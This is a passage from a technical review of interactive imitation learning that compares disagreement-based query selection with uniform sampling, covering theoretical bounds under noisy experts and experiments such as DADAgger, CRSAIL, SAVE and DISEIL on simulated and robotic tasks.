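If the expert in the braking example answers wrongly 10% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 14 answers is 77%. If the expert brakes by mistake at 50 metres, the algorithm places the threshold above 50 and never queries distances near 35 again.

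If a person's mistakes were independent, asking each question several times and taking the majority answer would correct them fairly efficiently. But a person's answers are often least consistent near the threshold between braking and coasting, where the two seem about equally good. An active learner asks most of its questions there, so it gets the least reliable labels.

In the theory, noise also includes cases where no available policy matches the expert, as on the cluttered table with its partly blocked camera view. Asking the expert again doesn't help there, because the learner can't see the information that the expert acts on.

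*Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) proved that with arbitrary noise, the number of queries needed in its interactive model is about the number of labels needed under uniform sampling multiplied by the noise rate (the error rate of the best available classifier). A noise rate of 5% therefore gives only a 20-fold reduction, which doesn't grow as the learner aims for higher accuracy. Ordinary active learning achieves even this reduction only in special cases. A survey, *Active Learning* (2020), cites a similar result by Kääriäinen that active learning typically gives no exponential improvement when no candidate classifier is exactly right.

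Milder noise leaves more room for savings. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) assumes that for every candidate h and the best candidate h*,

Pr(h(x) ≠ h*(x)) ≤ κ · [err(h) − err(h*)]^α,

where err is the error rate, κ is a positive constant and α lies between 0 and 1. This means that any candidate nearly as accurate as the best one must also give nearly the same answers. If the disagreement coefficient is bounded too, the number of labels grows more slowly than the number of examples. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) gives a method that needs at most about log |H| times as many queries as the best possible algorithm, where |H| is the number of candidates. That is reassuring about the algorithm, but on a hard problem the best possible algorithm may need many labels too.

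If the best available policy has an error rate of up to ε* on the state distributions that RAIL encounters, RAIL's extra cost can be as high as (ε* + ε)T³. For 100 steps, this limit exceeds the maximum possible cost once ε* passes 0.0001, so the guarantee is useless for almost any realistic learner.

Noise in the expert weakens the case for choosing among the learner's states, but it makes labelling those states more important. Under the result that Sriraman and colleagues proved for behaviour cloning, an expert that acts at random 10% of the time in a 100-step task requires about 46,000 times as many recorded rollouts as a noise-free expert, because only about one rollout in 38,000 contains no random action. With queries on the learner's own states, the requirement grows only with the square of T.

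### Asking only when the answer could change

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) studied selective queries to a noisy expert in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*. Their algorithm, RAVIOLI, decides at each step of the learner's rollout whether to query the expert.

With two actions, the rule is simple. The learner estimates a number f(s) between −1 and 1, where the expert brakes with probability (1 + f(s))/2. It also computes Δ(s), the furthest that any model still consistent with the past labels could be from f(s). It asks the expert if

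|f(s)| ≤ Δ(s).

An estimate of f(s) = 0.4 corresponds to an expert who brakes 70% of the time. If Δ(s) = 0.3, the true value lies between 0.1 and 0.7, so braking is the expert's preferred action and the learner doesn't query the expert. If Δ(s) = 0.5, the true value could be as low as −0.1, so the learner does query. An ensemble's variance is a rough substitute for Δ(s), but five networks can agree while a sixth that fits the data equally well does not. Computing Δ(s) exactly requires searching all the models that fit the data, which is seldom possible for a large neural network.

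RAVIOLI's guarantee depends on the expert's *margin*, the gap in probability between its most likely action and the next. Suppose the margin is always above some value m in the states that the expert's preferred actions lead to. For a finite set of models F, both the learner's total extra cost and the number of queries then stay bounded, apart from logarithmic factors, however many rollouts the learner makes. The limit on queries is of order

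(T² / m²) · log |F| · E,

where E is the *eluder dimension*, roughly the longest series of states in which each answer could still surprise a learner that had fitted all the earlier ones. DAgger would go on labelling T states in every rollout.

The expert needs a clear preference only along its own path. This suits human experts, who may drive confidently on a normal road but hesitate in an emergency that the learner caused.

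But E can be very large. If each of 100 candidate policies departs from a standard rule in a different situation, a label in one situation gives no information about the other 99, so the learner has to check them all. Sekhari and colleagues proved a lower bound of this kind. For a certain set of about 100 models and 10,000 cases, any algorithm that makes fewer than about 100 queries can make about 100 extra mistakes, even if the expert's preferences are clear. Selective sampling saves the most queries when answers generalise, as in the braking example, and few when each exception has to be found separately.

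### One state per rollout

A guarantee for uniform sampling from the learner's states gives selective rules something to beat. STAGGER, the method from *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* that labels one state per rollout, has such a guarantee. Li and Zhang assume that the expert is deterministic, that it is one of the B policies the learner can represent, and that one wrong action adds at most u to the cost if the expert then takes over. After N labels, STAGGER's extra cost is, with high probability, at most about

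uT log B / N.

In the analysis of STAGGER, each recorded state and action takes one unit of effort, and each interactive label takes C units. C is at least 1 because a person has to understand an unfamiliar situation before answering. If the total cost of a rollout can't exceed R, the bound for behaviour cloning with the same total effort is about RT log B / (CN). STAGGER's guarantee is therefore better if C is well below R/u.

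For a task with T = R = 100, u = 5 and log B = 10, limiting the extra cost to 1 takes about 5,000 interactive labels or 100,000 recorded ones, again ignoring constants. STAGGER therefore takes less total labeling effort as long as an interactive label takes less than 20 times the effort of a recorded one. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, u equals R and STAGGER no longer needs fewer labels.

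STAGGER benefits from retraining after every label. When the expert labels an entire rollout, all T labels concern the same outdated learner, which can increase the number of labels needed by a factor of T. However, STAGGER needs a new rollout for each label, or 5,000 rollouts in this example. Li and Zhang ignore the effort of running rollouts, which is reasonable for a fast simulator but not for a robot that someone has to reset by hand.

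STAGGER draws its states uniformly, so the theorem supports labelling the learner's states but not selecting those with the most disagreement. By the ratio bound, if only a fifth of the draws were uniform and the rest followed an arbitrary rule, the guaranteed limit on how much worse the learner does than the expert would be five times as high for the same N. Selection would have to choose states well enough to make up for this, and neither theorem guarantees that it would.

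Li and Zhang also show that the learner's own states can be a poor place to start collecting labels. In their example, an expert drives along a cliff edge and occasionally drifts onto a safe slope. A wrong move on the edge is fatal. A wrong move on the slope leads to a rest area that the expert never visits, so behaviour cloning has no examples of how to leave it. STAGGER's early learners keep going over the edge, so they collect few useful labels. A combined method, WARM-STAGGER, learns the edge from demonstrations and then needs only a small, fixed number of queries to learn how to leave the rest area. It matches the expert here, while the other two methods can each fall far short even with many more labels.

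### Limits that no choice of labels removes

Some errors remain however well the learner chooses its questions. Foster and colleagues proved that for any number of rollouts n, there is a task with two states and two actions on which every algorithm, interactive or not, has an expected extra cost of at least a constant times T/n. This holds even if a wrong action never adds more than 1 to the total cost.

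A simple case shows how such a limit can arise. Each rollout has a 1-in-n chance of starting in an unusual state and staying there for all T steps, and the learner can't guess the right action in that state. After n rollouts, there is about a 37% chance that the unusual state has never come up. The expert can't label a state that no rollout has visited, so no rule for choosing among the visited states would help.

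Progress can be slower still if the expert acts at random. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists the known lower bounds, under which halving the remaining gap takes at least about twice as many demonstrations if the expert is deterministic and about four times as many if it acts at random. The guarantee is weaker for a learner that can represent the expert's values but not its policy. In Viano and colleagues' theorem, the number of queries rises 16-fold each time the gap halves, although this is an upper limit and a better method might need fewer.

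Foster and colleagues' limit applies when start states arrive by chance, at the rate they occur in the task. In a simulator, researchers can often choose the start state themselves. If their pool of start states includes the unusual one, they can run the learner from it directly instead of waiting about n rollouts for it to appear. The limit then no longer applies, but the learner's success depends on whether the pool includes the unusual state.

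## Does choosing by disagreement beat uniform sampling in experiments?

Theory does not guarantee that a selective rule will beat a uniform draw from the same pool, so the case for choosing by disagreement depends on experiments. Few experiments include the uniform draw. Researchers more often compare a selective method with DAgger, which labels every state, or with a learner that gets no new labels. A selective method can look good in both comparisons for reasons unrelated to its selection rule.

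### What a fair test holds fixed

Suppose a cloned learner succeeds in 60% of its attempts. The expert labels 1,000 states from its rollouts, chosen by disagreement, and the retrained learner succeeds in 83%. If the expert instead labels 1,000 states drawn uniformly from the same rollouts, the retrained learner succeeds in 80%. Choosing by disagreement therefore adds 3 percentage points over uniform sampling. The other 20 points come from labeling states from the learner's own rollouts, which both methods do.

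Isolating those 3 points requires giving both learners the same expert, the same number of labels, training updates and rounds of retraining, and the same start conditions in the final test. Both methods also need to choose from the same pool of states. If one chooses from the latest learner's rollouts and the other from all rollouts so far, the first has fresher states, whatever its selection rule. The label count should exclude repeats, because a second copy of the same demonstration gives the learner no new information.

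Boyalakuntla and colleagues ran a matched comparison on the cluttered table that varied whose states the expert labelled. The result supports labelling the learner's states, but it doesn't support any particular way of choosing among them.

Chance variation between training runs can also hide a real difference between methods. If scores from repeated training runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, three runs per method leave a standard error of about 4 points on the difference, which is too large to reliably detect a true gain of 3 points. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), which covers how to choose wildlife data for people to label, therefore treats repeated random baselines as a minimum standard. It cites a finding that the reported performance of random sampling varied by as much as 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings. It also cites cases where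 selective rules did no better than random ones, particularly when the initial data were scarce, the batches were large or the test data differed from the training data.

### Gains without a uniform control

The power-converter study, *Robust Neural Policy Distillation of Long-Horizon FCS-MPC*, chose its training data by measured disagreement between the learner and the expert. The converter raises 120 volts to 180 and needs a choice among four switching modes every 20 microseconds. The expert program looks five steps ahead and takes 342 microseconds per choice on the test computer, which is too slow, while the learner, a small neural network, takes 18 microseconds.

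The researchers first trained the learner on 203,998 expert labels from simulated circuits with varied voltages, loads and components. They then let it control the circuit, ran the expert on every state it visited, and added 50,000 states where the two chose different modes to the training data. For comparison, they also trained a learner without these added states. The tests covered normal conditions (scenario 1), varied input voltage and load (scenario 2), and the same variations with component values up to 30% off (scenario 3). Lower is better for both measures below.

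| Scenario | Current error without / with mismatches | Voltage overshoot without / with mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2885 / 0.2118 | 7.7 V / 7.1 V |
| 2 | 1.0585 / 0.1954 | 12.4 V / 10.6 V |
| 3 | 0.2815 / 0.2935 | 6.0 V / 5.4 V |

In scenario 2, the mean squared error in the current fell by 82%. In scenario 3, it rose by 4%, although the overshoot fell by a tenth. The varied training circuits mattered much more in scenario 3. When the researchers removed them and kept the mismatches, the current error was 23.02, almost 80 times as high.

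The smaller differences in the table may be noise, because the results depend heavily on the details of the test. In scenario 2, the full method has a current error of 0.076 in the same paper's main results, compared with 0.1954 in the table, and an overshoot of 25.5 volts, compared with 10.6. In scenario 1, the paper's two current errors for the full method, 0.096 and 0.2118, differ by more than the errors of the two learners in the table do.

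The experiment compared the full method with a learner without mismatches, one without varied circuits and one without expert labels. None was trained with ordinary, unfiltered DAgger or on 50,000 states drawn uniformly from those the learner visited. The experiment therefore shows that adding labels on the learner's states can help, which was already likely, but not that keeping only the mismatches was better than keeping everything.

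The finished learner matched the expert in 92% of test states. If mismatches also made up about 8% of the states it visited during collection, a uniform draw of 50,000 would contain about 4,000 of them. The researchers added 0, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 mismatches to the same starting data. Even small numbers reduced the voltage spikes, and most measures were fairly stable between 1,000 and 8,000. By this rough estimate, the 4,000 mismatches in a uniform draw might have been enough to provide most of the benefit, and the draw would also have included 46,000 examples of correct behaviour.

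At 12,000 mismatches, several measures of overshoot got worse again. The researchers suspect that the data contained too many states near the boundaries between switching modes, and that the expert's labels are less consistent in states it rarely visits. They don't explain why the main learner used 50,000 mismatches, over four times the largest number in this test.

The paper concludes that a few thousand extra expert queries bring most of the improvement, but that figure counts only the labels the filter kept, and the expert had to answer many more queries to produce them. At a mismatch rate of 8%, finding 4,000 mismatches takes about 50,000 queries, and finding 50,000 takes about 620,000. This expert can answer even 620,000 queries in under four minutes of computing. A person could not answer that many, so the result doesn't carry over to human experts.

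Some methods reduce queries, but researchers have often tested these, too, without a uniform control. In *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, CRSAIL made 28% as many queries as DAgger on the pushing task, but the experiment didn't include a version of DAgger that labels a random 28%. Hanczor's uniform sampling also needed far fewer labels than ordinary DAgger, partly because the learner retrained more often, so labeling a random subset might have achieved much of CRSAIL's reduction.

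The comparison between CRSAIL and other selective methods is better controlled, because the researchers plotted reward against the number of queries. On the double pendulum, CRSAIL earned the most reward at every query budget plotted. The average number of queries each method needed to reach the expert's level is less reliable, because it leaves out runs that never reached it. ThriftyDAgger's average of 1,327 queries on the pushing task, with the largest initial dataset, comes from the only one of its five runs that succeeded.

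### Selective and random queries on the learner's states

In 2023, Haridas and colleagues tested their method, DADAgger, against random queries. The learner steered a simulated racing car from images. After each round of driving, the expert labelled a fixed share of the states, either those where dropout predictions varied most or a random selection. The researchers did five training runs per setting and recorded whether the learner completed a lap within ten rounds.

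| Share of visited states labelled | Random queries | 10 dropout predictions per state | 25 dropout predictions per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 20% | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 10% | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

At 40%, the choice made no difference. Haridas and colleagues think this is because consecutive camera frames look so alike that skipping some at random loses little. At 20%, only the dropout rule worked every time. The bottom row is unreliable because the paper's text contradicts it. According to the text, random queries never produced a lap at 10%, while the dropout rule sometimes did.

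The evidence at 20% is also weaker than reported. Haridas and colleagues give a p-value below 0.003, but an exact test comparing five successes out of five with two out of five gives about 0.17. Combining the two dropout settings lowers this to about 0.02, which is reasonable but not strong evidence of a difference.

The dropout rule raised the share of turns in the labelled data, which may explain the gain. Most of a lap is close to straight, so labels for every state, or for a random sample, mainly show the car going straight. In a further experiment that started with no data, the rule collected 746 labelled states over 50 rounds, and a new learner trained on them once could drive the lap. A learner trained on the original 1,139 demonstration states could not. That experiment had no random-query version, so the 746 states may have been better partly because they came from the learner's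 own driving.

Uncertainty doesn't always help: on Hanczor's reaching task, it did no better than a uniform draw. De Baecke and colleagues used a signal closer to cost-weighted disagreement. Their learner copies a program that swings a pendulum upright as quickly as possible by rotating the arm it hangs from. Each label from the expert contains an action and the *time-to-go*, which is how long the expert would need to finish from that state. The learner predicts both. This is how the method, called self-informed sampling, chooses states:

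1. The learner attempts the task and predicts the time-to-go at every step, without any call to the expert.
2. A program checks whether the predictions count down by one time step, 0.03 seconds, at each step. It ignores brief noise and isolated jumps.
3. Where the countdown stalls, rises or shifts to a later finish, the program flags the start of the problem. States just before it also become candidates, because the mistake may have come earlier.
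4. The program draws states to send to the expert. States near a flag, early in the rollout or in a badly disrupted rollout are more likely to come up.
5. The expert plans from those states, and the learner trains on the plans.

For example, predictions of 0.90, 0.87 and 0.84 seconds are on schedule. If the next one is 1.10 and the countdown continues from there, the learner has lost 0.29 seconds, because the next prediction should have been 0.81. With V(s) as the expert's time-to-go in state s, the time lost in one step is

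0.03 + V(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the next state. This is exactly the cost-weighted disagreement when the cost is time, so self-informed sampling estimates that quantity with no expert labels beyond those the learner has already trained on. The estimate is only as good as the learner's predictions, but De Baecke and colleagues argue that a confidently wrong learner would seldom produce a steady countdown. The network sees only the current state, so it can't simply subtract 0.03 from its last answer.

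De Baecke and colleagues compared three ways of choosing states, keeping the rest of the training system the same. DAgger drew states uniformly from the learner's rollouts, and a second version chose them by the spread of 20 dropout predictions. The third, self-informed sampling, reached a comparable failure rate with less than half the data and in about a third of the training time, and it beat both other methods. This is good evidence that a well-chosen signal can beat uniform sampling, but it comes from one simulated system, and they don't report how much the results varied across repeated training runs.

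The final learner was about as reliable as its expert. In a test from 1,000 random start states, both succeeded from 91.5% of the states, and at least one succeeded from every state. The test included no learner trained on uniformly drawn states, so it shows that selective sampling can produce an expert-level learner, but not whether uniform sampling could too. The final training set was also large. The expert's plans contributed 1,189,320 data points, of which 708,312 remained after a program removed near-duplicates.

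Signals of this kind only work for tasks with a finish and a way to measure progress towards it. Swinging up a pendulum as quickly as possible has both, but keeping a car in its lane has no natural finish.

Giusti, Monsieur and Mrak introduced a more direct measure in STRIDE, also in 2026. STRIDE runs the learner and the expert and samples states according to the distance between their trajectories. It also tests the learner on a grid of cases that covers the task. De Baecke and colleagues, including Giusti, point out that distance from the expert's path is a poor guide to how well the learner is doing. A pendulum that swings up on the opposite side from the expert's can be far from the expert's path and still finish on time, while one close to it may be about to fall.

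The grid also scales poorly. With ten values for each of the four numbers that describe the pendulum's state, it has 10,000 cases, and with eight numbers it would have 100 million. De Baecke and colleagues didn't include STRIDE in their experiments, so they argued for their criticism of its signal but didn't test it.

### Choosing whole demonstrations

When the expert is a person guiding a robot arm, asking for a complete demonstration is often easier than asking for single actions. SAVE, the method in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), chooses which demonstrations to request for a robot that follows written instructions. It samples tasks using Schaul and colleagues' formula, with the learner's average uncertainty on each task as the score. With an exponent of 2.5, a task with twice the uncertainty of another is sampled 5.7 times as often. Within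 the sampled task, SAVE selects the most uncertain start condition for the demonstration.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, repeated this experiment on ten simulated household tasks. Each method selected five demonstrations per round for 15 rounds from the same 379 recordings, with 4,000 training updates per round. The uniform version picked one of the ten tasks at random, then a random start condition in that task. *VFD* and *GU* measure disagreement between two separately trained learners. The *kernel* scores use a single learner's internal representations to measure how far a start condition is from those in the training data. Success rates are averages over three training runs.

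| Way of choosing | Success after 75 queries | Average success during training | New demonstrations from 75 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over tasks, then start conditions | 54.7% | 44.5% | 46.3 |
| VFD, two learners | 61.9% | 49.2% | 69.3 |
| GU, two learners | 64.4% | 51.0% | 62.7 |
| Kernel score, input layers | 65.7% | 51.2% | 75 |
| Kernel score, action layers | 61.8% | 48.7% | 75 |

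All four selective versions finished 7 to 11 points ahead of uniform sampling. VFD's lead is only about 2.2 standard errors, which is weak evidence from three runs. But the advantage is unlikely to be luck, because the results of the original SAVE experiment were similar, with 54.6% for random choice, 64.0% for GU and 67.1% for VFD.

It may, however, have a simple explanation. The learner had already trained on the demonstrations for three of the ten tasks, and those stayed in the pool, so about 30% of uniform sampling's queries returned demonstrations the learner already had. Uniform sampling also drew some of the other demonstrations more than once. With this procedure, 75 queries should yield about 48 new demonstrations, which is close to the 46.3 that Keller and colleagues counted.

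The gap shrinks when the methods are compared at similar numbers of new demonstrations. After 50 queries, VFD had collected at most 50 new demonstrations and reached 56.7%, and GU reached 59.0%. Uniform sampling reached 54.7% with 46.3 new demonstrations. VFD and GU lead by only 2 to 4 points, about the size of the variation between runs. The comparison is imperfect because the uniformly trained learner had received 20,000 more training updates.

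A better control would draw uniformly from the 256 demonstrations the learner didn't have. An even simpler method would be to request more demonstrations of whichever task has the fewest. Keller and colleagues found that the number of demonstrations per task predicted success at least as well as any of the uncertainty scores, but they didn't try using it to choose data.

Selection also took computing time, which the comparison of labels leaves out. VFD took about 44 minutes per round on a graphics processor to train and run the second learner, compared with 37 minutes for the main one. With the same total computing time, the uniform learner could have trained for about twice as long. The first kernel score took only one minute.

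None of these scores compares the learner with an expert, but another part of Keller and colleagues' study comes close to testing outcome disagreement. They ran the learner and a stronger policy three times each from every start condition. The learner, which had trained on ten rounds of uniformly chosen data, succeeded about half the time, and the stronger policy succeeded about 80% of the time. They checked which signals could identify the starts within each task where handing over to the stronger policy was worthwhile. On their scale, 0 is no better than ordering the starts at random, and 1 is the best order in hindsight.

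The best uncertainty score reached 0.11, and VFD reached 0.07. Ranking the start conditions by the difference in results between one rollout of each policy reached 0.27 when the researchers checked the ranking against the other two pairs of rollouts. A single measurement of outcome disagreement therefore predicted where an expert would help better than any of the uncertainty scores did. It was still imprecise, because 44% of the variation in the learner's results came from repeated rollouts with the same start condition. The experiment tested when to hand over control, so it doesn't show whether training on demonstrations from those starts would have produced a better learner.

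### The comparisons side by side

No matched test has yet shown that choosing training data by measured disagreement with the expert beats uniform sampling. The power-converter study measured disagreement but had no uniform control, and the studies with a uniform control used estimates of disagreement or substitutes for it. Khanal and colleagues added a different control, which samples uniformly from recorded failures instead of from all start conditions and corrects one failure per round.

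| Study | How it chose data | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power converter | Measured mismatch with the expert | No added mismatches | Current error 82% lower in scenario 2, 4% higher in scenario 3 |
| CRSAIL | Distance from labelled states | DAgger with every state labelled, and other selective methods | 3% to 37% as many queries as DAgger; no random-subset control |
| Haridas and colleagues | Spread of dropout predictions | Random draw from the learner's states | 5 of 5 runs succeeded against 2 of 5 with 20% labelled; no difference with 40% |
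| Hanczor | Learner's uncertainty | Uniform draw from the latest rollout | No gain on the reaching task |
| De Baecke and colleagues | Breaks in the predicted time-to-go | Uniform draw from the learner's states, and dropout uncertainty | Comparable failure rate with less than half the data |
| Keller and colleagues | Disagreement between two learners | Uniform draw of tasks, then start conditions | 61.9% and 64.4% success against 54.7%, with more new demonstrations |
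| Keller and colleagues | Distance from training demonstrations | Uniform draw of tasks, then start conditions | 61.8% and 65.7% success against 54.7%, with more new demonstrations |

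## Does this selection reach rare failure modes?

Overall success can rise while a rare failure mode stays as common as before. If one cause makes the learner fail from 1% of start conditions, removing it adds at most one percentage point to the success rate, which is less than the usual variation between training runs. Researchers therefore have to count such failures separately to find out whether selective sampling reaches them.

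### The chance of missing a rare mode

If each query has a probability p of landing in some mode, n independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For M modes with probabilities p₁ to p_M, the expected coverage after n queries is therefore

1 − [(1 − p₁)ⁿ + … + (1 − p_M)ⁿ] / M.

In the earlier pool of 1,000 start conditions, 10 (1%) belong to the rare mode. Fifty uniform draws from the whole pool miss it with probability 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605. Under the mixture of 20% uniform and 80% targeted draws, each draw lands in the rare mode with probability 0.116, so 50 draws miss it with probability about 0.002.

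One demonstration may not teach the learner much. *Beyond the Majority* (2026) trained one robot policy on a full dataset and another on a version with few demonstrations of some tasks. On those tasks, the second policy was four times as likely to fail while approaching its target. If the learner needs at least three demonstrations of a rare mode, counting repeats, the mixture supplies them 94% of the time, and uniform sampling from the whole pool does so 1.4% of the time.

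These figures assume that the pool contains the ten rare failures. If the learner has run from only 100 random start conditions, the probability that the pool lacks the failure mode is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366, and no weighting can recover it. The mixture nearly always finds the mode when it is present, so the total chance of missing it is about 0.37, which is closer to the 0.605 of uniform sampling than to 0.002.

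A larger pool of rollouts is more likely to include rare failure modes. A 95% chance of seeing a mode at least once takes 299 rollouts if the mode occurs in 1% of them and 2,995 if it occurs in 0.1%, or roughly 3 divided by the frequency. If there are ten separate modes at 1% each, 299 rollouts include all ten only about 60% of the time. Running 2,995 rollouts is practical in a simulator, but on a real robot that needs a minute per attempt, it takes 50 hours, plus the time spent resetting the scene.

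### Spreading demonstrations across failure modes

DISEIL, the method that Khanal and colleagues built, groups failures before deciding which to correct. It works as follows:

1. The learner attempts the task from fresh start conditions, and a program marks each failure at the step where the learner's loss first stays high.
2. The program describes each marked moment with six numbers. For a task where an arm pushes a block, these are the block's position and orientation (two numbers each), how far through the rollout the trouble began, and the distance between arm and block.
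3. A clustering algorithm groups similar failures. It tries between two and six groups and keeps the number that separates the failures best.
4. Only groups within one member of the largest are eligible. Among these, the program takes the one with the highest average peak loss, after marking down groups that resemble those it has recently corrected.
5. A language model reads up to three failures from the chosen group and requests a demonstration, either from a marked state or from a new start condition between several of them.
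6. The expert demonstrates, and the learner retrains from scratch.

DISEIL was tested on five simulated tasks: crossing a small grid with obstacles, pushing a T-shaped block into place (Push-T), lifting a cube, wiping a surface and opening a door. Each task had one version where the learner knew the exact state and one where it saw images. The learners started with success rates between 43% and 67%, and each method then collected 20 demonstrations. DISEIL had the highest average success in all ten settings, with one tie. Its lead over the best other method averaged 2.8 points and never exceeded 5.6. The budget counted demonstrations rather than time, and DISEIL's demonstrations may take the expert longer because they start earlier in the task.

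In three of the settings, Khanal and colleagues also tried simpler ways to choose which failure to correct. Each figure is the success rate after 20 demonstrations.

| Way of choosing | Grid, images | Push-T, exact state | Door, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw from recorded failures | 89.1% | 82.3% | 80.0% |
| Failure with the highest loss | 89.1% | 92.0% | 81.8% |
| Nearest failure not yet corrected | 89.5% | 92.5% | 84.2% |
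| Most typical failure in the largest group | 90.8% | 94.2% | 87.0% |
| Full DISEIL | 91.3% | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| Best method from other researchers | 89.1% | 94.1% | 84.2% |

Uniform sampling here draws only from failures, so it already avoids demonstrations of what the learner can do. It still scored 2.2, 13.8 and 8.6 points lower than DISEIL. Always correcting the failure with the highest loss closed most of that gap on Push-T, little of it on the door task and none of it on the grid task.

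The fourth row keeps the grouping but replaces the language model's request with a fixed rule. This version beats the highest-loss rule by an average of 3.0 points, compared with 4.4 for full DISEIL, so most of the gain seems to come from grouping the failures. The evidence is moderately strong. DISEIL's standard errors were 0.6 points on the grid, over nine training runs, and 1.6 and 1.5 points on the robot tasks, over five runs each. If the highest-loss rule varied as much, its deficit is about two and a half standard errors on the grid, three on the door and slightly under two on Push-T.

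### Why equally novel demonstrations had different effects

Khanal and colleagues measured how novel each demonstration was by computing the learner's loss on it before retraining. A high loss means the learner would not have predicted the expert's actions. Demonstrations chosen by the highest-loss rule were about as novel as DISEIL's, but the learner trained on them succeeded less often than the one trained on DISEIL's. The average difference in loss was 0.02, while DISEIL's demonstrations had average losses between 2.6 and 3.6 on the robot tasks.

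Success depends on what all 20 demonstrations cover together, but novelty describes only one demonstration at a time. Suppose the learner has one weakness with a peak loss of 3.0 that takes eight demonstrations to fix, and several others with a peak loss of 2.9 that take three each. The highest-loss rule may choose eight demonstrations in a row for the first weakness. All eight can look novel, because the loss there stays high until the learner improves. Eight demonstrations could instead have fixed two of the other weaknesses, with two left over toward fixing a third.

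Khanal and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the highest-loss rule keeps selecting from the same small region. They haven't confirmed this, because they didn't count how many demonstrations went to each group under either rule.

Grouping failures badly can lower success more than not grouping them at all. Fixing the number of groups in advance, instead of letting it change from round to round, lowered average success by 4.1 points with two groups, 4.6 with three, 7.4 with four and 6.7 with five. Removing the grouping lowered it by 4.4 points. With too few groups, DISEIL may treat two different failures as one, correct the first and then give the second lower priority as if it had also been corrected. With too many, it splits one failure across several groups, so correcting the failure in one group doesn't lower its priority in the others.

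The groups also only approximate failure modes as defined here, because failures can look alike without sharing a cause. The language model labeled 84% to 91% of the failures in a typical group as having the same cause, but no person checked these labels.

Choosing demonstrations well mattered most when there were few of them. Averaged over the three settings, DISEIL led the best other method by 9.07 points with 10 demonstrations, 2.87 with 20 and 2.83 with 40. Its success rate kept rising, but the other methods improved faster, probably because enough corrections will cover most weaknesses however they are chosen.

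### When a rare mode gets its turn

DISEIL's size rule makes rare failure modes less likely to be selected in the early rounds. For example, the first round on Push-T with images had 42 failures. If these fell into groups of 20, 19 and 3, only the two larger groups would be eligible. In the settings where Khanal and colleagues kept the necessary records, only one group was eligible in 56% to 84% of rounds.

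The rule is sensible because it is hard to tell a rare failure mode from a one-off accident with only one example. Without the rule, a single disastrous rollout unlike any other could form its own group, have the highest average loss and receive that round's demonstration.

Rare failure modes become eligible for demonstrations as common failures become less frequent. On Push-T with images, the number of failures per round fell from 42 to 2 over the 20 rounds, and DISEIL treats each failure as its own mode once fewer than four remain. DISEIL screens 60 fresh rollouts per round on Push-T, so a mode found in 1% of start conditions would appear in about 45% of rounds, usually as a single failure. It would almost certainly appear at some point in the experiment, but it would have little chance of getting a demonstration before the last few rounds, and a budget of 10 demonstrations might run out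 before then.

Khanal and colleagues report overall success but give no success rate or number of demonstrations for any single failure mode, in either the main text or the appendices. DISEIL's gains could therefore come entirely from fixing common failures sooner.

Some failures can never be selected. The Push-T expert can rotate the block in only one direction, so the system excludes start conditions that require rotating it the other way. This avoids useless demonstrations, but the learner gets none for those cases.

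### By frequency, by severity or in equal shares

A simplified calculation shows how each way of dividing demonstrations affects a rare mode. It starts with the 60 common and 10 rare failures from the earlier pool and assumes that every four demonstrations of a mode halve that mode's failures without affecting the other. The table gives the average number of failures left.

| How demonstrations are divided | After 10: common / rare | After 40: common / rare |
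|---|---|---|
| By original frequency, 6 to 1 throughout | 13.6 / 7.8 | 0.2 / 3.7 |
| By current frequency, updated each time | 15.5 / 6.9 | 0.8 / 0.7 |
| Equal shares | 25.2 / 4.2 | 1.9 / 0.3 |
| To whichever mode has more failures left | 10.6 / 10.0 | 0.8 / 0.7 |

With 10 demonstrations, minimizing total failures conflicts with reducing rare ones. Sending all 10 to the common mode leaves the fewest failures in total, 20.6, but doesn't reduce rare failures. Splitting them equally between the two modes removes more than half of the rare failures but leaves 29.4 in total. With 40 demonstrations, the conflict mostly disappears, and it matters more whether the allocation rule adjusts as failures are fixed. Keeping the original 6-to-1 split wastes demonstrations on a common mode that is already nearly fixed.

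Dividing demonstrations among failure modes by their current frequency is the easiest option, because a uniform draw from the latest failures does it automatically. It needs no clustering, so it can't be harmed by a poor grouping, and it suits a task where all failures are about equally bad. DISEIL's large lead over a uniform draw on Push-T doesn't follow from this calculation, which assumes that all failures are equally easy to fix and that all demonstrations in a mode are equally useful.

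When some failures do more damage than others, severity is a reason not to select by frequency alone. If each rare failure does six times as much damage as a common one, the two modes start out equally important, since 10 × 6 = 60. Weighting by severity requires an estimate of the damage. DISEIL's severity score, the average peak loss, doesn't provide one, because a robot can have a low loss while it confidently knocks something over.

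Giving each failure mode an equal share of the demonstrations makes sense if nobody knows how often each mode will occur in use, or if the learner must meet a minimum standard in every mode. A mode that makes up 1% of a simulated pool might be far more common in a particular factory. But the allocation depends on where someone draws the boundaries between modes. Splitting one mode into two gives it two shares, and a freak accident gets as many demonstrations as a failure that happens every day. DISEIL's experiments didn't include equal shares.

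### Which failures a gate notices

A gate that calls the expert during a rollout may respond to some kinds of failure and miss others, even though it never sorts failures into modes. In *MoE-DAgger*, Heo, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted responses and misses by kind of failure for several gates on a real robot arm. The arm had to push a cube over a line on a shelf, withdraw and return to its starting position. The task had two versions, one on the lower shelf and one on the upper.

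Their learner is a *mixture of experts*, a network with several specialised parts, here one for each of five phases of the task: approaching, lining up, pushing, withdrawing and returning. (These parts are unrelated to the human expert who supplies the labels.) At each step, a component called the *router* gives every part a weight, and the learner's action is the weighted average of the parts' outputs. *Entropy* measures how evenly the weights are spread, and a high value suggests uncertainty about the current phase.

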